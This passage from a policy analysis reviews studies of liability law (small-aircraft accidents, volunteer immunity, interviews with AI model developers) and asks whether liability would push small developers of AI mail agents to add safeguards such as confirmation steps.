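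An AI company that sells access to its model could supervise mail tools instead of refusing to serve them, whereas a polymer maker had little control over a finished jaw joint. Open-weight models also differ from polymers because people who have downloaded one can keep using it, and would risk losing supply only when they wanted the next version.

### Accidents in small aircraft

Patents are a poor measure of safety, since many inventions have nothing to do with it. Two studies of small aircraft looked at accidents directly. In 1994 Congress barred product liability claims against the makers of small planes once a plane was more than 18 years old. The owners of about 65% of the fleet immediately lost the right to sue. Manufacturers could hardly redesign planes they had sold decades earlier, so any sudden change in accidents probably came from owners and pilots.

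Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft between 1982 and 2003. Half had been in an accident, and the researchers weighted the figures to represent the whole fleet. They estimated that when owners could no longer sue, the yearly chance of an accident fell by about 11%, from 7.4 to about 6.6 accidents per 1,000 aircraft.

The researchers checked this in several ways. Planes that reached the age limit after the law passed showed almost the same fall. When the researchers pretended Congress had acted in 1987, the effect disappeared. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes suggested a fall of about 15%, but it was too imprecise to rule out chance. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012), the published paper, reached the same conclusion. Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution blog post,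 *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, puts the final estimate at 13.6%.

Helland and Tabarrok attribute the change to moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will bear the loss. After the law changed, owners retired old planes sooner, and pilots filed more flight plans and wore seat belts more often. Night flying in the affected planes fell by about two-thirds, although the data on flying hours covered only two years under the new law. Some of the extra safety therefore came from flying less, which is a drawback for people who wanted to fly.

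Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found a different way that liability had made flying more dangerous. Manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, which Nelson and Drews say cut sales of new small planes by 90%. Owners kept flying old ones, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to build their own planes, which crash more often.

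Something similar could happen with software. If liability led developers to withdraw maintained mail tools, the clinic's employee might ask an AI coding assistant to write one, and nobody outside the clinic would check it. This is only a guess based on the aircraft case, but writing a small tool is now much easier than building a plane.

The evidence on pilots applies better to the clinic than to the hobbyist. Shielding the hobbyist from liability could make the clinic check its software more carefully, just as pilots flew more carefully. But pilots are trained and risk their own lives, while a clinic employee who uses an agent to tidy a mailbox may know nothing about agents and risks the health of patients, who can take no precautions.

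Helland and Tabarrok also deliberately excluded the main benefit that supporters of liability expect, which is that makers will take more care before release. Their work is most relevant to old code that its author no longer controls. It weakens the case for applying liability to past releases, as the AI LEAD Act would, but it can't show whether liability would lead someone to add a confirmation step to a new tool.

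### Volunteers and immunity from lawsuits

Charity volunteers are closer to the hobbyist in one important respect, because they work unpaid and can stop. Between 1984 and 1997, 29 states and the District of Columbia gave volunteers in general some immunity from lawsuits, and the federal Volunteer Protection Act extended similar protection to the other states. *Letting Good Deeds Go Unpunished* (Horwitz and Mead, 2009) used seven national surveys from 1988 to 2001, with a total of 19,132 respondents, to test whether people with immunity volunteered more.

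In the raw figures, 57% of people in places with immunity had volunteered in the past year, compared with 48% elsewhere. Horwitz and Mead then adjusted for differences in income, age, education and other characteristics. The table shows how much higher volunteering was under weaker immunity, which mostly covers ordinary negligence, and under stronger immunity, which also covers worse conduct.

| Comparison | Weaker immunity | Stronger immunity |
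|---|---|---|
| Controlling for personal and state characteristics | 7.5 percentage points | 8.2 points |
| Also controlling for the year of the survey | No difference | 3.0 points, could be chance |
| Controlling for lasting differences between states instead | 5.2 points, could be chance | 0.4 points, could be chance |

The large effect in the first row largely disappears in the second. Horwitz and Mead argue that many states had already passed their laws by 1988 and that the federal act took effect everywhere at once in 1997, so controlling for the year removes much of the effect of immunity. That explanation is fair, but it also means their data can't reliably separate immunity from other changes over time. Another of their tests is harder to reconcile with an effect of immunity. After 1997, volunteering rose even in states that already had immunity, and the federal act had no separate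 effect in states where immunity was new.

If immunity did encourage volunteering, it probably did so by reducing fear of lawsuits. Horwitz and Mead found only 60 cases against volunteers in about 40 years of written court decisions, and only seven of those from 1978 to 2006 were straightforward negligence claims. They cite a 1988 Gallup survey in which 16% of charity directors said they had withheld their services for fear of liability, although only 2% had ever been sued. Horwitz and Mead suggest that telling volunteers about the actual risk might work better than changing the law. This may also be true for software authors, since reported negligence suits against them are rare too.

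Unlike the hobbyist, a volunteer works for an organisation. In the cases Horwitz and Mead found, the claimant had almost always sued the charity or government agency too, so the volunteer's savings were at little risk. A hobbyist's tool can also injure people in many places at once, which a volunteer football coach can't do. The surveys recorded whether people volunteered but not how careful they were. Even if the largest estimate is right, it suggests only that immunity would produce more free tools, some of which might be unsafe.

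### What AI developers say about legal risk

Interviews show more directly how people who publish AI models think about responsibility. In *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the United States and the European Union about the documentation they write for models on Hugging Face and GitHub. Three worked only as individuals, and five others combined individual work with a job in industry or academia. Nine also let the researchers examine their documents.

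Some of these developers tried to pass responsibility for misuse to their users. One said his team pasted the same disclaimer into every model's documentation so people would know "we are not liable for anything". Another wanted a broad licence like the MIT licence because he had no control over who abused his model. Some hesitated to describe appropriate uses at all because they wondered whether this might make them accountable when someone used the model differently.

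This reluctance resembles the predicted effect of liability on testing and record-keeping. It also seems like a legal mistake for someone like the hobbyist, since a specific warning would protect them better in court than a general disclaimer.

Copyright had a clearer effect on what developers disclosed. Some had trained on material they had no licence to distribute, and they withheld details of their data to avoid legal trouble. Legal risk made documentation worse in this case, but the risk was of claims by copyright owners rather than by people the model might injure.

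Developers often left out safety information for reasons unrelated to the law. They told Tang and colleagues that they didn't know how to measure bias or invented facts, or that nobody read the sections on risks. One thought tests for bias existed, but his start-up put efficiency first because it was easier to market. Another developer's documentation gave a serious account of his model's risks, which an ethics team in his organisation had helped to write. For these developers, ready-made tests and expert help would probably improve safety work more than the threat of damages.

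Tang and colleagues recruited only people who had documented published models, so their sample excluded anyone whom fear of liability had stopped from publishing. People who volunteer to talk about documentation may also care about it more than most. The researchers did not compare developers under different liability rules, so they can't say whether those who pasted in disclaimers would have tested more under a stricter law. They studied people who build or adapt models, whereas the mail agent's author only connected an existing model to a mailbox.

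Many open-source developers may not know which rules apply to them. In a 2025 survey by the Linux Foundation's research arm, about six in ten respondents had little or no familiarity with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Awareness may have grown since manufacturers' reporting duties began in September 2026, but developers who know about the law may still not change their code because of it.

### Why the responses differ

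In both the interviews and the industry studies, people looked for a cheap way to reduce their exposure to liability. For a software author, the cheapest is to paste in a disclaimer, which costs nothing but doesn't make the tool any safer. For the polymer suppliers, whose warnings had failed to protect them, it was to give up a small market. The manufacturers Viscusi and Moore studied couldn't leave their main business so easily, and a safer design protected their profits from it.

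On this reading, the hobbyist is more likely to disclaim responsibility or withdraw the agent than to do $4,000 worth of work on a confirmation step. The manufacturers' extra research is weak evidence against this, because the hobbyist has no profits to protect. The evidence conflicts on how readily unpaid people withdraw. Horwitz and Mead's simplest comparison suggests that many potential volunteers stay away when they could be sued, but the developers in the interviews published despite worrying about liability. The disclaimers may have reassured them, or developers who were more worried may never have published.

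None of these studies measured the effect of liability on small AI developers' safety work. To measure it, researchers would have to compare similar developers under different rules and record changes such as adding confirmation steps, testing for prompt injection or taking projects down. Public repositories keep dated records of most such changes, so this research would be easier than it was for aircraft.

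Researchers could study the effects of liability by following paid and free tools before and after December 2026, when the EU's new product liability rules start to treat a paid tool very differently from a free one with the same code. They would have to account for developers who stop charging to avoid the rules, and for AI coding assistants, which are making safeguards easier for everyone to build over the same period.
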